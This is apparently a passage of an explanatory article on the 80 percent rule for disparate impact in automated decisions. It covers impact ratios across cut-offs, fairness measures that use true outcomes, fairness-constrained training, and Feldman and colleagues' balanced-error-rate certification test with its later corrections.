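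Definition 1.1 omits much of section 4(D). It leaves out statistical significance and counts only the people in the data, not the wider applicant pool, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. It also compares the minority with a majority that the analyst picks in advance, rather than with the group that has the highest selection rate.

### Training data, test data and live decisions

Developers normally train a classifier on one part of their records and keep the rest for testing. The ratio on the training part is not very informative, because a flexible classifier can memorise the decisions in those records and reproduce their ratio.

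Narla's study shows how misleading training data can be. One of its models, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), predicted pupils' results in mathematics and was right about every pupil in its training data. Narla then used a standard tool to set separate cut-offs for boys and girls that would equalise their selection rates. The gap between the sexes on new pupils grew from 24 percentage points to 36 when the tool set the cut-offs using the training data, but shrank to less than 1 when it used records that the forest had not seen.

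A ratio from test data is a forecast, because the test records usually come from the same past period as the training records. Next year's applicants may differ, the employer may move the cut-off, and managers may overrule the program. Only live decisions give the ratio that section 4(D) describes. An employer can track that ratio easily because, as *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) points out, checking for equal selection rates requires no knowledge of the true outcomes. The employer therefore doesn't have to wait to learn who does the job well.

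Narla also tested a monitor that adds up, step by step, how far the gap in selection rates exceeds 10 percentage points, and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. In a simulated drift, it flagged five models seven or eight steps after the drift began. It missed one whose gap peaked at about 13 points. Nine other models triggered the alarm almost at once, because the adjustment meant to fix them had never brought their gaps below 10 points.

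### One score gap, three cut-offs

Many classifiers produce a score first and then say yes to everyone above a cut-off. Suppose a tool scores applicants for a job, the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the minority's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the cut-off is t standard deviations above the majority's average, and d is the gap between the averages, then

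impact ratio = [1 − Φ(t + d)] / [1 − Φ(t)]

where Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below t. An employer who wants to select half of the majority sets the cut-off at the majority's average. That is half a standard deviation above the minority's average, and only 31 percent of the minority score higher.

| Majority selected | Minority selected | Impact ratio | Difference in points |
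|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 0.87 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 19.1 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | 6.3 |

The tool and the applicants are the same in every row, but the tool passes the 80 percent rule in the first and fails badly in the last. With this score gap, it passes only if the employer selects more than about 81 percent of the majority. If the employer selects 10 percent of the majority, the tool passes only if the gap is below about an eighth of a standard deviation. Personnel psychologists have known for decades that the ratio depends on the selection rate, and *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off* gives a table of these ratios for a range of score gaps and selection rates. A scoring tool's ratio therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the cut-off that produced it.

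The last column shows the most common alternative to the ratio, the difference in selection rates. Researchers, including Narla, often treat a difference below 10 percentage points as acceptable. By that convention, the tool fails when it selects 90 percent of the majority and passes when it selects 10 percent, the reverse of its results under the 80 percent rule. The difference measures how many people per hundred lose a place, while the ratio compares one applicant's chances with another's and is therefore stricter when places are scarce. Both change with the cut-off, even if the gap in scores stays the same. Developers can calculate both at every plausible cut-off before anyone uses the tool, which is a good reason to follow Raghavan and Kim's recommendation that they use a combination of measures.

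### Measures that use the true outcome

An impact ratio of 1 and a difference of 0 both mean statistical parity, which computer scientists also call demographic parity. In their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton and Haas (2020) separate measures of this kind from those that also depend on whether the classifier's decisions were correct. The best known of the second kind is equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates, meaning that the classifier must select the same share of the people in each group who would do the job well. Predictive equality requires equal false-positive rates, meaning that the classifier must select the same share of the people in each group who would do the job badly. Equalised odds requires both.

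These measures can contradict the 80 percent rule even when the classifier makes no mistakes. If 50 of 100 majority applicants and 35 of 100 minority applicants would do the job well, a classifier that selects exactly those applicants fails the rule, because the minority selection rate is only 70 percent of the majority rate.

| Classifier | Majority selected | Minority selected | Impact ratio | True-positive rates (majority, minority) | False-positive rates (majority, minority) | Accuracy |
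|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Adjusted to pass the rule | 50 | 41 | 0.82 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 9% | 97% |
| Adjusted to reach parity | 41 | 41 | 1.00 | 82%, 100% | 0%, 9% | 92.5% |

A perfect classifier selects exactly the people who would succeed, so its impact ratio is the ratio of the groups' true success rates. If the lower rate is less than four-fifths of the higher, the classifier fails the 80 percent rule even though it satisfies equalised odds, and it can pass only by making mistakes. More generally, when true rates differ, no classifier that carries any information about the outcome can satisfy both statistical parity and equalised odds.

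It would be too quick to conclude that the measures with true outcomes are better. They require someone to know those outcomes, and an employer rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. The outcomes on record may also be unfair. If supervisors underrate the minority's work, a classifier that predicts their ratings perfectly will have equal true-positive rates and will pass the supervisors' bias on. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, draw the line here. They favour the ratio where past decisions may be biased, and call it potentially "rather misleading" where one can tell whether those decisions were right. (Whether parity is the right aim at all is a separate dispute.)

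### Building the ratio into training

Training normally adjusts a classifier's internal weights until it makes as few errors as possible on past records. Zafar and colleagues, whose paper reached its final form in 2017, added a second demand. Their "p%-rule" generalises the 80 percent rule to any threshold and checks both directions:

min(π0/π1, π1/π0) ≥ p/100

Requiring a ratio of at least 80 percent is awkward to build into training. The ratio changes only when someone's decision switches between yes and no. Most small adjustments to the weights don't switch any decisions, so they provide no information about which direction would improve the ratio. The requirement is also non-convex, which means that training can end at a solution far from the best one.

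Zafar and colleagues therefore used a stand-in. They measured each person's distance from the boundary, positive on the yes side and negative on the no side, and calculated the covariance between that distance and the protected attribute:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

Here zᵢ is the group of person i, coded 0 or 1, z̄ is the average of those codes, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary. If men lie further towards yes than women on average, the covariance moves away from zero. Lowering c, the limit on the covariance, forces the two groups' average distances closer together. This condition is convex, so the classifier remains easy to train, and once trained it does not use the protected attribute as an input.

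Limiting the covariance limits the gap between the two groups' average distances from the decision boundary, but the 80 percent rule compares the share of each group above the boundary. Suppose the distances are normally distributed with an average of −1 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The covariance is zero, yet 16 percent of the first group and 31 percent of the second get a yes, a ratio of 0.51. Zafar and colleagues say they observed the link between covariance and the ratio only in experiments. A developer who uses their method still has to calculate the ratio afterwards.

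In those experiments, tighter limits on the covariance gave higher ratios. One test used census records of 45,222 people, with sex as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the outcome to predict. The classifiers raised the ratio by changing some men's predictions to no and some women's to yes, often with a small loss of accuracy. On 41,188 records from a bank's marketing campaign, with age as the protected attribute, they raised it only by changing predictions from yes to no for members of the favoured group, because that reduced accuracy less. A variant that forbade this reached the same ratios with lower accuracy.

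### What the constraint costs

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, published in final form in 2018, worked out where the loss of accuracy comes from. They began by removing the fraction. Requiring π0/π1 ≥ 0.8 is the same as requiring

π0 − 0.8 π1 ≥ 0

which is a weighted sum of two rates and much easier to analyse. It is also equivalent to a limit on how well someone could guess a person's group from the decision, with the two kinds of wrong guess weighted 5 to 4. (The certification test uses a related quantity, the balanced error rate, which weights them equally.)

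They then derived the most accurate classifier for a given trade-off between accuracy and fairness. If it may use the protected attribute, it applies a different fixed cut-off to each group. If it may not, it selects an applicant when

η(x) > c + λ(η̄(x) − c̄)

where η(x) is the probability that someone with record x would succeed, η̄(x) is the probability that they belong to the majority, c is the ordinary cut-off, and λ and c̄ are settings that the developer tunes. With a positive λ, an applicant whose record looks typical of the majority faces a higher bar. So even a classifier that never sees anyone's group ends up estimating it. In practice a developer can train one model for success and another for group membership, and then combine them, without retraining either to try a different trade-off.

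A fairness constraint reduces accuracy only through the decisions it changes. Rejecting someone with a 55 percent chance of success raises the probability of an error from 45 to 55 percent, while rejecting someone with a 95 percent chance raises it from 5 to 95 percent. The loss is therefore small when many applicants are close to the cut-off and large when the classifier predicts nearly everyone's outcome with high confidence. There is no loss if the best unconstrained classifier already meets the required level of fairness. Otherwise, the loss depends on how much the attributes that predict success also reveal the protected attribute.

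In the hiring table above, where the classifier is certain about every applicant, passing the rule lowers accuracy by 3 points and reaching parity lowers it by 7.5. Selecting both groups at the same rate, anywhere from 35 to 50 percent, achieves parity with 15 errors. Accuracy is therefore the same whether the employer rejects 15 good majority applicants or hires 15 poor minority ones.

Making some decisions at random can reduce the accuracy lost in reaching parity. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a small example in which a classifier that doesn't use randomness can reach parity only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, and either choice is wrong half the time. A classifier that accepts half of one group at random can reach parity with an error rate of 37.5 percent. However, few employers would want to tell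 applicants that they were rejected by chance, and the same person could get a different answer on a second try.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still no standard method for training large neural networks under fairness constraints. It offers a set of test problems, built on US census data, for comparing candidate methods.

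The usual shortcut for equalizing selection rates is to add a penalty for unequal rates to the training objective and adjust its weight by trial and error. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, instead require each group's selection rate to equal the rate for the whole population. Their algorithm sets the penalty weights automatically during training. They warn that replacing an exact requirement with one that allows some slack can change the solution in ways that are hard to predict. The 80 percent rule allows a great deal of slack, so training for parity and training for a ratio of 0.8 may produce quite different classifiers.

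Another approach is for a firm to repeat the same training procedure many times and keep the model with the smallest gap in selection rates. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the records, so models of similar accuracy can have noticeably different gaps. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) provides a rule for when to stop, which puts an upper limit on the likely gain from one more model. In its tests on credit and housing data, each extra model after about 60 improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. This is probably the least controversial method, since it needn't sacrifice any accuracy, but it can only find models that the ordinary training procedure could produce.

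The third approach adjusts a finished model's cut-offs, and Narla's results for it are mixed. Separate cut-offs narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and data set where it was above 20 points, but widened it in three of the four where it was below 5 points. For one model that predicts who passes the bar exam, the ratio of minority to majority pass predictions rose from 0.64 to 0.96.

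The loan model's ratio also improved, falling from 2.8 to 0.97, but the model reached parity by predicting default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income quarter. It had previously predicted default for less than 4 percent, and the true rate was 20 percent. Poorer borrowers were worse off than before. Part of this comes from Narla's set-up, which also had the tool weigh the two kinds of error differently from the original model. Even so, an improved ratio isn't enough to judge a model without the two rates behind it.

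### More than two groups

Feldman and colleagues handle several groups by comparing each one with the majority. Suppose a classifier selects 50 percent of white applicants, who are the majority, 60 percent of Asian applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.84, which passes. The Guidelines require a comparison with the highest rate, here the Asian rate, which gives a ratio of 0.70 and fails.

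The fixed comparison can also miss a disparity that favors the minority group. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested how programs built on language models treat invented applicants whose names suggest a race and sex. The ratio to the highest-rated group fell below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons. In that comparison, a hiring task, Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50 percent of the profiles with names typical of white men and 65 percent of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.77. With white men as the majority in Definition 1.1, the ratio would be 1.29, which passes the 80 percent rule. The test used only 24 profiles, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat real applicants.

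Zafar and colleagues can limit the covariance for sex and for race at once, but their method can miss a gap that affects Black women in particular, as can the agencies' separate comparisons by sex and by race. A developer can treat every combination of sex and race as a separate group, but the groups then shrink quickly, and a few people can determine the result.

This happened in Narla's study of COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups. Adjusting the cut-offs of a logistic regression model, a simple, widely used classifier, widened that gap from 55 points to 71. Among groups with at least 30 members, which made up more than 99 percent of the test data, the same adjustment narrowed the gap from 39 points to 19.

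A minimum group size is a blunt remedy because it excludes small groups altogether. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes scoring each subgroup by the part of its gap that chance cannot explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. In the bus company's results, the 20-point gap on the written test, with an interval from 9 to 31, would score 9. The 10-point gap in overall hiring would score 0 because its interval, from −4 to 24, includes zero. A companion training method, SAFER, mainly penalizes gaps with strong statistical support. In tests with many small subgroups, it gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the methods it was compared with, and where no gap had such support, it left accuracy almost unchanged.

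The smaller a subgroup is, the larger its gap must be before SAFER does much to correct it. This keeps a classifier from losing accuracy to correct gaps that are only noise, but it also gives the least protection to people in the subgroups with the fewest records.

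## Certifying a data set with Feldman and colleagues' test

Calculating an impact ratio requires data on decisions, which outsiders often can't get. A company may keep its hiring algorithm secret, or may not have run it yet. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of data access in outside audits of algorithms, covers auditors who have each person's records, including their group and true outcome, but can't see the model or its outputs. This can happen when people donate their own data for an audit.

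Feldman and colleagues designed a test in which the tester examines only the data and works out whether any decision based on them could fail the 80 percent rule. If none could, the tester certifies the data set, and the certificate is meant to cover every algorithm that might use it.

Feldman and colleagues explain the idea with two characters. Alice runs an algorithm that decides whom to hire. The law forbids her to use the protected attribute X, in this case sex, and she says she uses only the other attributes, Y. Bob has to check that her algorithm will not cause disparate impact, but he can't see it. He reasons that an algorithm can select men and women at different rates only if its inputs differ between them. If nobody can guess an applicant's sex from Y better than by chance, any algorithm that uses only Y will select both sexes at about the same rate. Alice can keep her algorithm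 secret, and Bob's conclusion also applies to decisions she has not yet made.

The argument relies on Alice's honesty about leaving out X. Feldman and colleagues admit that a lie would be hard to detect, but say it makes no functional difference whether she uses X itself or a proxy with the same effect. The harm to applicants is the same either way, but the certificate covers only the data Bob tested. His finding that Y does not reveal sex gives applicants no protection if the algorithm also receives their sex, or other data that he never saw.

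A government could avoid that problem by controlling the data. Agarwal and Deshpande describe a regulator that releases data to users, such as recruitment agencies, only in a form that prevents any classifier from violating a fairness guarantee.

### The balanced error rate

Bob needs a measure of how well someone can guess X from Y. Ordinary accuracy won't do. If 900 of 1,000 applicants are men, a predictor that always answers "man" is right 90 percent of the time and has learned nothing about the applicants. Feldman and colleagues use the balanced error rate, or BER, which is the plain average of the error rates on the two groups. For a predictor f that guesses X from Y,

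BER = ½ [ Pr(f(Y) = 0 | X = 1) + Pr(f(Y) = 1 | X = 0) ]

The first term is the share of the majority that the predictor mistakes for minority members, and the second is the share of the minority that it mistakes for majority members. A predictor that always answers "man" is right about every man and wrong about every woman, so its BER is one half, the same as for tossing a coin. A perfect predictor has a BER of 0. If a predictor's BER is above one half, reversing its answers brings it below one half, so the lowest BER that any predictor can reach on a data set is always between 0 and one half. A high minimum helps Alice, because it means that sex is hard to predict from her data.

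### From the impact ratio to the error rate

Theorem 4.1 of the paper connects the BER to the 80 percent rule. The proof starts by using a hiring decision as a guess about the applicant's group. Suppose Bob knows only whether the warehouse hired someone. He guesses that the people it hired are men and the people it rejected are women. He is wrong about the men it rejected, a share 1 − π1 of all men, and about the women it hired, a share π0 of all women. The BER of his guesses is

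BER = (1 + π0 − π1) / 2

When the warehouse hires 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the BER is (1 + 0.3 − 0.5)/2 = 0.40. The hiring decisions therefore predict an applicant's sex only slightly better than chance, which would give a BER of 0.50.

If the impact ratio π0/π1 is 0.8 or less, then π1 is at least 1.25 π0. Putting that into the formula gives

BER ≤ (1 + π0 − 1.25 π0) / 2 = ½ − π0/8

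Feldman and colleagues' threshold is ½ − β/8, where β is the minority selection rate. For the warehouse, it is 0.5 − 0.3/8 = 0.4625. The warehouse's BER of 0.40 is lower, as it must be for a ratio of 0.6. If the warehouse had hired 24 women instead of 18, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, and the BER and the threshold would both have been 0.45.

This proves one direction of the theorem. If a classifier fails the 80 percent rule, then some predictor of the protected attribute has a BER of at most ½ − β/8. Certification relies on the contrapositive, that if no predictor has a BER that low, no classifier fails the rule.

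For the other direction, suppose that a predictor of sex has a BER at or below the threshold. Alice could hire exactly the people it classifies as men. By the same formula, π1 would then be at least π0 + β/4. If π0 equals β, π1 is at least 1.25 times π0, so the ratio is at most 0.8. Feldman and colleagues conclude that a data set admits disparate impact if and only if some predictor has a BER of at most ½ − β/8. This argument depends on the condition that π0 equals β.

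For a threshold other than 0.8, the same steps give

BER threshold = ½ − (β/2)(1/τ − 1)

where τ is the lowest acceptable ratio. If τ is 0.9, the threshold is ½ − β/18, which is closer to one half and so harder to stay above.

All these thresholds are near one half, because at a ratio of 0.8 the decisions are only weakly related to sex. The relationship weakens further as the selection rate falls. At a β of 2 percent the threshold is 0.4975, close to the 0.5 expected from coin-tossing. Feldman and colleagues point out that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it does not intend to hire. That would lower β and make its discrimination harder to detect.

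### Running the test

Bob's procedure has four steps:

1. Take the protected attribute X out of the records and keep it as the thing to predict.
2. Train a predictor of X from the remaining attributes, aiming for the lowest possible BER, and measure the BER on records that it has not seen. Call the result ε.
3. Estimate β, the share of the minority with the favourable outcome in the data.
4. Calculate ½ − β/8. If ε is higher than this, certify the data set.

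Suppose Bob's best predictor has a BER of 0.47. If the records show that 30 percent of the minority were hired, the threshold is 0.4625 and the data pass. If only 20 percent were hired, the threshold is 0.475 and the same attributes fail.

For the second step, Feldman and colleagues adapted a support vector machine, a standard classifier that seeks the boundary that best separates two groups. Finding the exact boundary with the lowest BER is computationally intractable, so they minimised a common substitute for the number of errors. They also weighted errors on the smaller group more heavily. With 900 men and 100 women, mistaking a woman for a man counts nine times as much as mistaking a man for a woman.

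When Bob knows only a range for β, Feldman and colleagues advise him to use the lowest value, which gives the highest threshold and is therefore the most cautious choice.

### The original experiments

Feldman and colleagues tried the procedure on three data sets. The smallest comes from the firefighters' promotion exam at issue in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. It lists the race of each of 118 candidates, the exam they took (lieutenant or captain), and their oral, written and combined scores. The researchers put Black and Hispanic candidates into one non-white group. They treated everyone with a combined score of at least 70 percent as promoted, although the real number of promotions depended on the vacancies.

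The German credit data set describes 1,000 people, each with 20 attributes and a label of good or bad credit. The protected attribute was age, split at 25 because earlier researchers had found the most discrimination with that cutoff. The Adult income data set describes 48,842 people from the US census, with 14 attributes each. The task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute was sex.

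Three unaltered data sets would have given few results, so the researchers used 21 versions of each. These were the original and ten versions from each of two repair methods, which removed information about the protected attribute in steps of 10 percent. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these versions: logistic regression, a support vector machine, and naive Bayes, which treats each attribute as separate evidence. The classifiers' predictions of the protected attribute gave the BER, and their predictions of the recorded outcome gave the impact ratio.

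They then plotted the ratio against the BER. Almost every result with a BER above the threshold also had a ratio above 0.8, as the theorem predicts. (In one sentence of the paper, they mistakenly write that classifiers above the threshold will have disparate impact.) The exceptions were a few points very close to the threshold, where the data passed but the classifier failed the 80 percent rule. The researchers attributed these to error in the estimate of β. Other points just below the threshold had ratios below 0.8, which suggested to them that the threshold was not overly cautious.

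Many classifiers passed the 80 percent rule on data that had failed the test. This is consistent with the theorem, because a failed test means only that some classifier could have a low ratio. For each version of the data that failed, at least one of the three classifiers had a ratio close to or below 0.8.

These results are encouraging but don't test the claim that a certificate covers every classifier. All three classifiers were trained to predict the recorded outcomes, and none was trained to produce a low ratio. The 63 data sets were also variations on just three originals. The test sets were sometimes very small. The Ricci test set was a third of the records, about 39 people. If these split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of a BER near one half is about 0.08, while the threshold is never more than 0.125 below one half.

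The certificates also covered only part of each record. The repair methods need attributes with an order, such as age or years of education, so the researchers removed all the others. In the Adult data, these included family relationship, which has values such as "husband" and "wife" that reveal many people's sex. An employer whose algorithm used that attribute could not rely on a certificate for the data without it.

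### Two calculations that break the guarantee

The test can go wrong even with the best possible predictor and unlimited data, as small invented data sets show. Suppose that 11 percent of the majority and 5 percent of the minority hold a certain professional badge, and that nothing else in the records differs between the groups. The best predictor classifies badge-holders as majority members and everyone else as minority members. It misclassifies 89 percent of the majority and 5 percent of the minority, so the lowest possible BER is (0.89 + 0.05)/2 = 0.47.

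In the past the employer hired 30 percent of the minority. With β = 0.30 the threshold is 0.4625, so the data pass. But a new algorithm that selects only badge-holders would choose 5 percent of the minority and 11 percent of the majority, a ratio of 0.45, which the certificate was supposed to rule out.

Now suppose that everyone in the majority and 88 percent of the minority hold the badge. The best predictor again classifies badge-holders as majority members. It makes no errors on the majority and is wrong about 88 percent of the minority, so the lowest BER is 0.44. If the employer hired 40 percent of the minority in the past, the threshold is 0.45 and the data fail the test.

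Yet no algorithm that uses these data can select the minority at less than 0.88 times the majority's rate. If an algorithm selects a share s of badge-holders, the majority's selection rate is s. The minority's rate is at least 0.88 s, and higher if the algorithm also selects people without the badge. So the data fail the test even though every algorithm that uses them would pass the 80 percent rule.

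Both errors come from using the wrong β. In the proof, β is the minority selection rate of the classifier that has the disparate impact. Bob instead estimates it from the recorded outcomes, and Alice's algorithm may select at a completely different rate. In the first example, the rule that selects badge-holders has a β of 0.05, which gives a threshold of 0.494. The BER of 0.47 is below that, so with the right β the data correctly fail. In the second example, the same rule has a β of 0.88 and a threshold of 0.39, and the data pass. The theorem therefore holds only when β is the classifier's own rate, which Bob can't know for an algorithm he can't see.

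This problem is likely to arise in practice. An employer that buys screening software because it has too many applicants will probably select a smaller share of them than before, as in the first example. In the original experiments, by contrast, the classifiers learned from the same outcomes used to calculate β, which probably helps explain why so few errors appeared.

### Which classifiers a certificate can cover

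Part of the guarantee survives. Any classifier's decisions can serve as guesses about the group, with a BER of (1 + π0 − π1)/2, and no guesses can have a lower BER than the best predictor's. So for every classifier that uses the data,

π1 − π0 ≤ 1 − 2 × (lowest BER)

This limit on the difference in selection rates needs no β. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, credit it to Feldman and colleagues and two later papers. One of these, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), proves it for an "adversary", a predictor that developers train to guess the protected attribute. The best possible adversary must do at least as well as one that copies the classifier's decisions.

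A limit on the difference becomes a limit on the ratio once the minority selection rate is known. If the rates can differ by at most 6 points and the minority's rate is 24 percent, the majority's is at most 30 percent and the ratio is at least 0.8. At higher selection rates the ratio can only be better. Bob can therefore state the lowest minority selection rate at which his certificate is valid:

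| Lowest BER | Largest possible difference in selection rates | Ratio guaranteed above 0.8 if the minority selection rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 2 points | 8% |
| 0.48 | 4 points | 16% |
| 0.47 | 6 points | 24% |
| 0.45 | 10 points | 40% |
| 0.42 | 16 points | 64% |

A certificate in this form would have been correct for the first badge example. Bob would have told Alice that her data were safe for any algorithm that selects more than 24 percent of the minority, which would not have covered the badge rule because it selects only 5 percent. To certify data for a tool that selects 10 percent of the minority, the BER would have to be above 0.4875, which few data sets are likely to reach without repair.

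Later researchers restated the theorem in ways that avoid the error, though they present their results as generalisations and not as corrections. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, a paper that reached its final form in 2019, use the selection rate of the classifier under examination in place of a single β. They also connect the BER to the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall into any one set of records. If d is this distance, then

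lowest BER = (1 − d)/2

and for every classifier that uses the data,

impact ratio ≥ 1 / (1 + d/π0)

In the first badge example, the set of records with a badge gives d = 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.06. For a classifier that selects 5 percent of the minority, the ratio is at least 1/(1 + 0.06/0.05) = 0.45, and the badge rule has exactly that ratio. This example shows that Feldman and colleagues' threshold cannot be tightened in general when one knows only the BER and the selection rate, although they had hoped that a better predictor would tighten it.

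In an appendix, Menon and Williamson showed that a predictor with a BER of ε always yields a classifier with a ratio of at most 2ε. Data with a lowest BER of 0.40 or less therefore fail regardless of β, because someone could use them to produce a ratio of 0.8 or lower. They also showed that a BER close to one half does not rule out disparate impact. If an algorithm selects one in a thousand majority applicants and no minority applicants, its ratio is 0, but its decisions predict the group with a BER of 0.4995. When the lowest BER is between 0.40 and one half, it does not by itself determine whether the data can produce disparate impact. Of the two badge data sets, only the first can, although it has the higher BER.

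Their 5-to-4 weighting of wrong guesses also provides an exact test that needs no β. Taking a minority member for a majority member is the mistake that costs 5. If a classifier's decisions serve as the guesses, it passes the 80 percent rule exactly when

4(1 − π1) + 5π0 ≥ 4

A predictor that predicts everyone is a minority member scores exactly 4, so the data set is safe if no predictor scores below 4. The test now gives the right result in both badge examples. In the first, the badge rule scores 4 × 0.89 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.81, so the data fail. In the second, it scores 5 × 0.88 = 4.4 and no other rule scores below 4, so the data pass.

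Menon and Williamson tried this on the German credit data. They trained predictors of varying quality by adding errors to the training labels, and found that the weighted error and the impact ratio agreed for every predictor. This agreement confirms the algebra, since both numbers come from the same counts, but it does not show that anyone had found the best predictor.

An exact test for every possible classifier is also extremely strict. A predictor scores below 4 if any combination of attribute values is more than 1.25 times as common in the majority as in the minority, no matter how few people have it. A data set with a dozen attributes per record will almost always contain such a combination, so hardly any real data set would pass without repair. Requiring a minimum selection rate, as in the table, excludes classifiers that select only a handful of people because of a rare combination,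 and probably gives most employers a more useful certificate.

### Weak predictors and small samples

Everything so far assumes that Bob has found the lowest possible BER. In practice he has the BER of the best predictor he managed to train, which can only be the same or higher. A low BER is conclusive, apart from sampling error, because it shows that someone can predict the group. A high BER leads to a certificate, but it may mean either that the data are safe or that Bob's predictor is poor.

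Suppose that majority applicants live in odd-numbered postcodes and minority applicants in even-numbered ones. A linear classifier that treats the postcode as a number will have a BER close to one half, but a decision tree or a lookup table could identify everyone's group. If Bob tests the data with the linear classifier and Alice's algorithm works like the decision tree, Bob will certify data that reveal the protected attribute completely.

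Feldman and colleagues knew that the test depends on the predictor and saw this as an advantage. As learning algorithms improve, they find subtler proxies for race and sex, but Bob can use the same algorithms to detect those proxies. This works only if Bob's methods keep up with Alice's. Jovanović and colleagues report that, in several studies, methods that rely on a trained adversary often greatly overestimated how fair their data were. Using the total variation distance doesn't solve the problem, because it is also hard to estimate when records have many attributes.

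Bob also has to work from a sample. Suppose he tests his predictor on 500 people from each group, and it is wrong about 47 percent of each. The 95 percent interval for its BER runs from about 0.44 to 0.50. With β = 0.30, the threshold of 0.4625 falls inside that interval, so the sample doesn't settle whether the data set passes. He would need about 8,500 people from each group for the interval to exclude the threshold. The estimate of β is also uncertain. With 500 minority applicants, β could plausibly be as low as 0.26, which would raise the threshold to 0.4675.

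Feldman and colleagues discuss both kinds of uncertainty and note that a range for the BER translates directly into a range for the ratio, but their procedure compares two single numbers. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) distinguishes an empirical certificate, computed from a sample, from the true certificate for the population that the sample came from. The empirical certificate covers only the decision rules that someone could build from the sample, and it may or may not be close to the true one.

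### Certificates with a stated confidence

Jovanović and colleagues say a practical certificate should hold with a high, stated probability for the particular sample in hand. It should not depend on assumptions about how the data are distributed or which classifier someone will train on them. Researchers should also show on real data that the resulting limit is tight enough to be informative. The team found no earlier method that met all these conditions.

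They simplified the data so that the best predictor is easy to find. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same record. No classifier can then distinguish between people in the same cell, so the best possible guess for each cell is the group that is relatively more common there. Instead of searching for a predictor, Bob only has to count how many members of each group fall into each cell and allow for sampling error.

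With the badge as the only attribute, there are two cells. If 110 of 1,000 majority members and 50 of 1,000 minority members hold it, the difference is 6 points, and the upper end of its 95 percent interval is about 8.4 points. Bob could say with reasonable confidence that no classifier using only the badge will produce selection rates further apart than that. The ratio would stay at or above 80 percent for any classifier that selects more than about a third of the minority. (The actual procedure in *FARE* handles many cells at once.) However, the certificate covers only the simplified records, which may be less useful for predicting who will do the job well.

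*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that lets the user choose the largest acceptable difference in selection rates and the acceptable risk of exceeding it. FRG sets aside part of the data and uses the rest to produce an altered version of the records and to train an adversary that predicts the protected attribute from the altered records. It then tests the adversary on the data set aside and calculates an upper confidence limit for the difference. If the limit is too high, FRG returns no solution rather than trying another version, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

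Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six earlier methods on three data sets, including Adult, and repeated each experiment 20 times. FRG kept the difference within the chosen limit in at least 90 percent of runs, as intended. Several earlier methods met the limit on the validation data used to tune them but often exceeded it on new data. *FARE* was also reliable, but its certified limits were often several times larger than the user wanted.

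The guarantee in FRG still assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the researchers train one and hope it is close to the best. They considered mathematical limits that would avoid this assumption but found them too loose to be useful. The 2025 method therefore deals with sampling error but shares Bob's problem with weak predictors.

It also limits the difference in selection rates, not the ratio. To guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8, the minority selection rate must be at least four times the permitted difference. The strictest limit in the Adult experiments, 4 points, is enough for the 80 percent rule only if the classifier selects at least 16 percent of the minority. The loosest limit, 16 points, requires at least 64 percent.

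Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use "certification" in a different sense in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, where they certify a finished model from its outputs. For each group, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the group's results and a target, such as the average for everyone. The calculation needs no assumptions about how the data are distributed and runs far faster than methods that resample the data repeatedly. This approach avoids the problems with β and with weak predictors, because an auditor who can get a model's decisions doesn't need to guess what an unseen algorithm might do with the data.

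However, Tang and colleagues issue a certificate whenever the intervals are compatible with no difference, which makes certificates easiest to get when there is little evidence. Under this rule, the firm that selected 9 of 10 men and 6 of 10 women would get a certificate, although its ratio is 0.67. An auditor could instead require the whole confidence interval for the ratio to lie above 0.8. The firm would then not qualify, because its interval starts at about 0.39. The employer that selected 50 percent of 5,000 men and 47 percent of 5,000 women has a statistically significant disparity, but it would qualify because its interval starts at 0.90.

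## Repairing data that fail the test

Few real data sets would pass the certification test without changes, so Feldman and colleagues designed a repair. If Bob finds that Alice's data reveal applicants' sex, Alice can ask for an altered version that doesn't. The repair changes the attributes Y but leaves the recorded outcomes C alone, so a classifier can still learn from those outcomes. It is also meant to preserve the order of applicants within each group, because Alice still wants to hire the stronger ones.

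### The same rank in a common distribution

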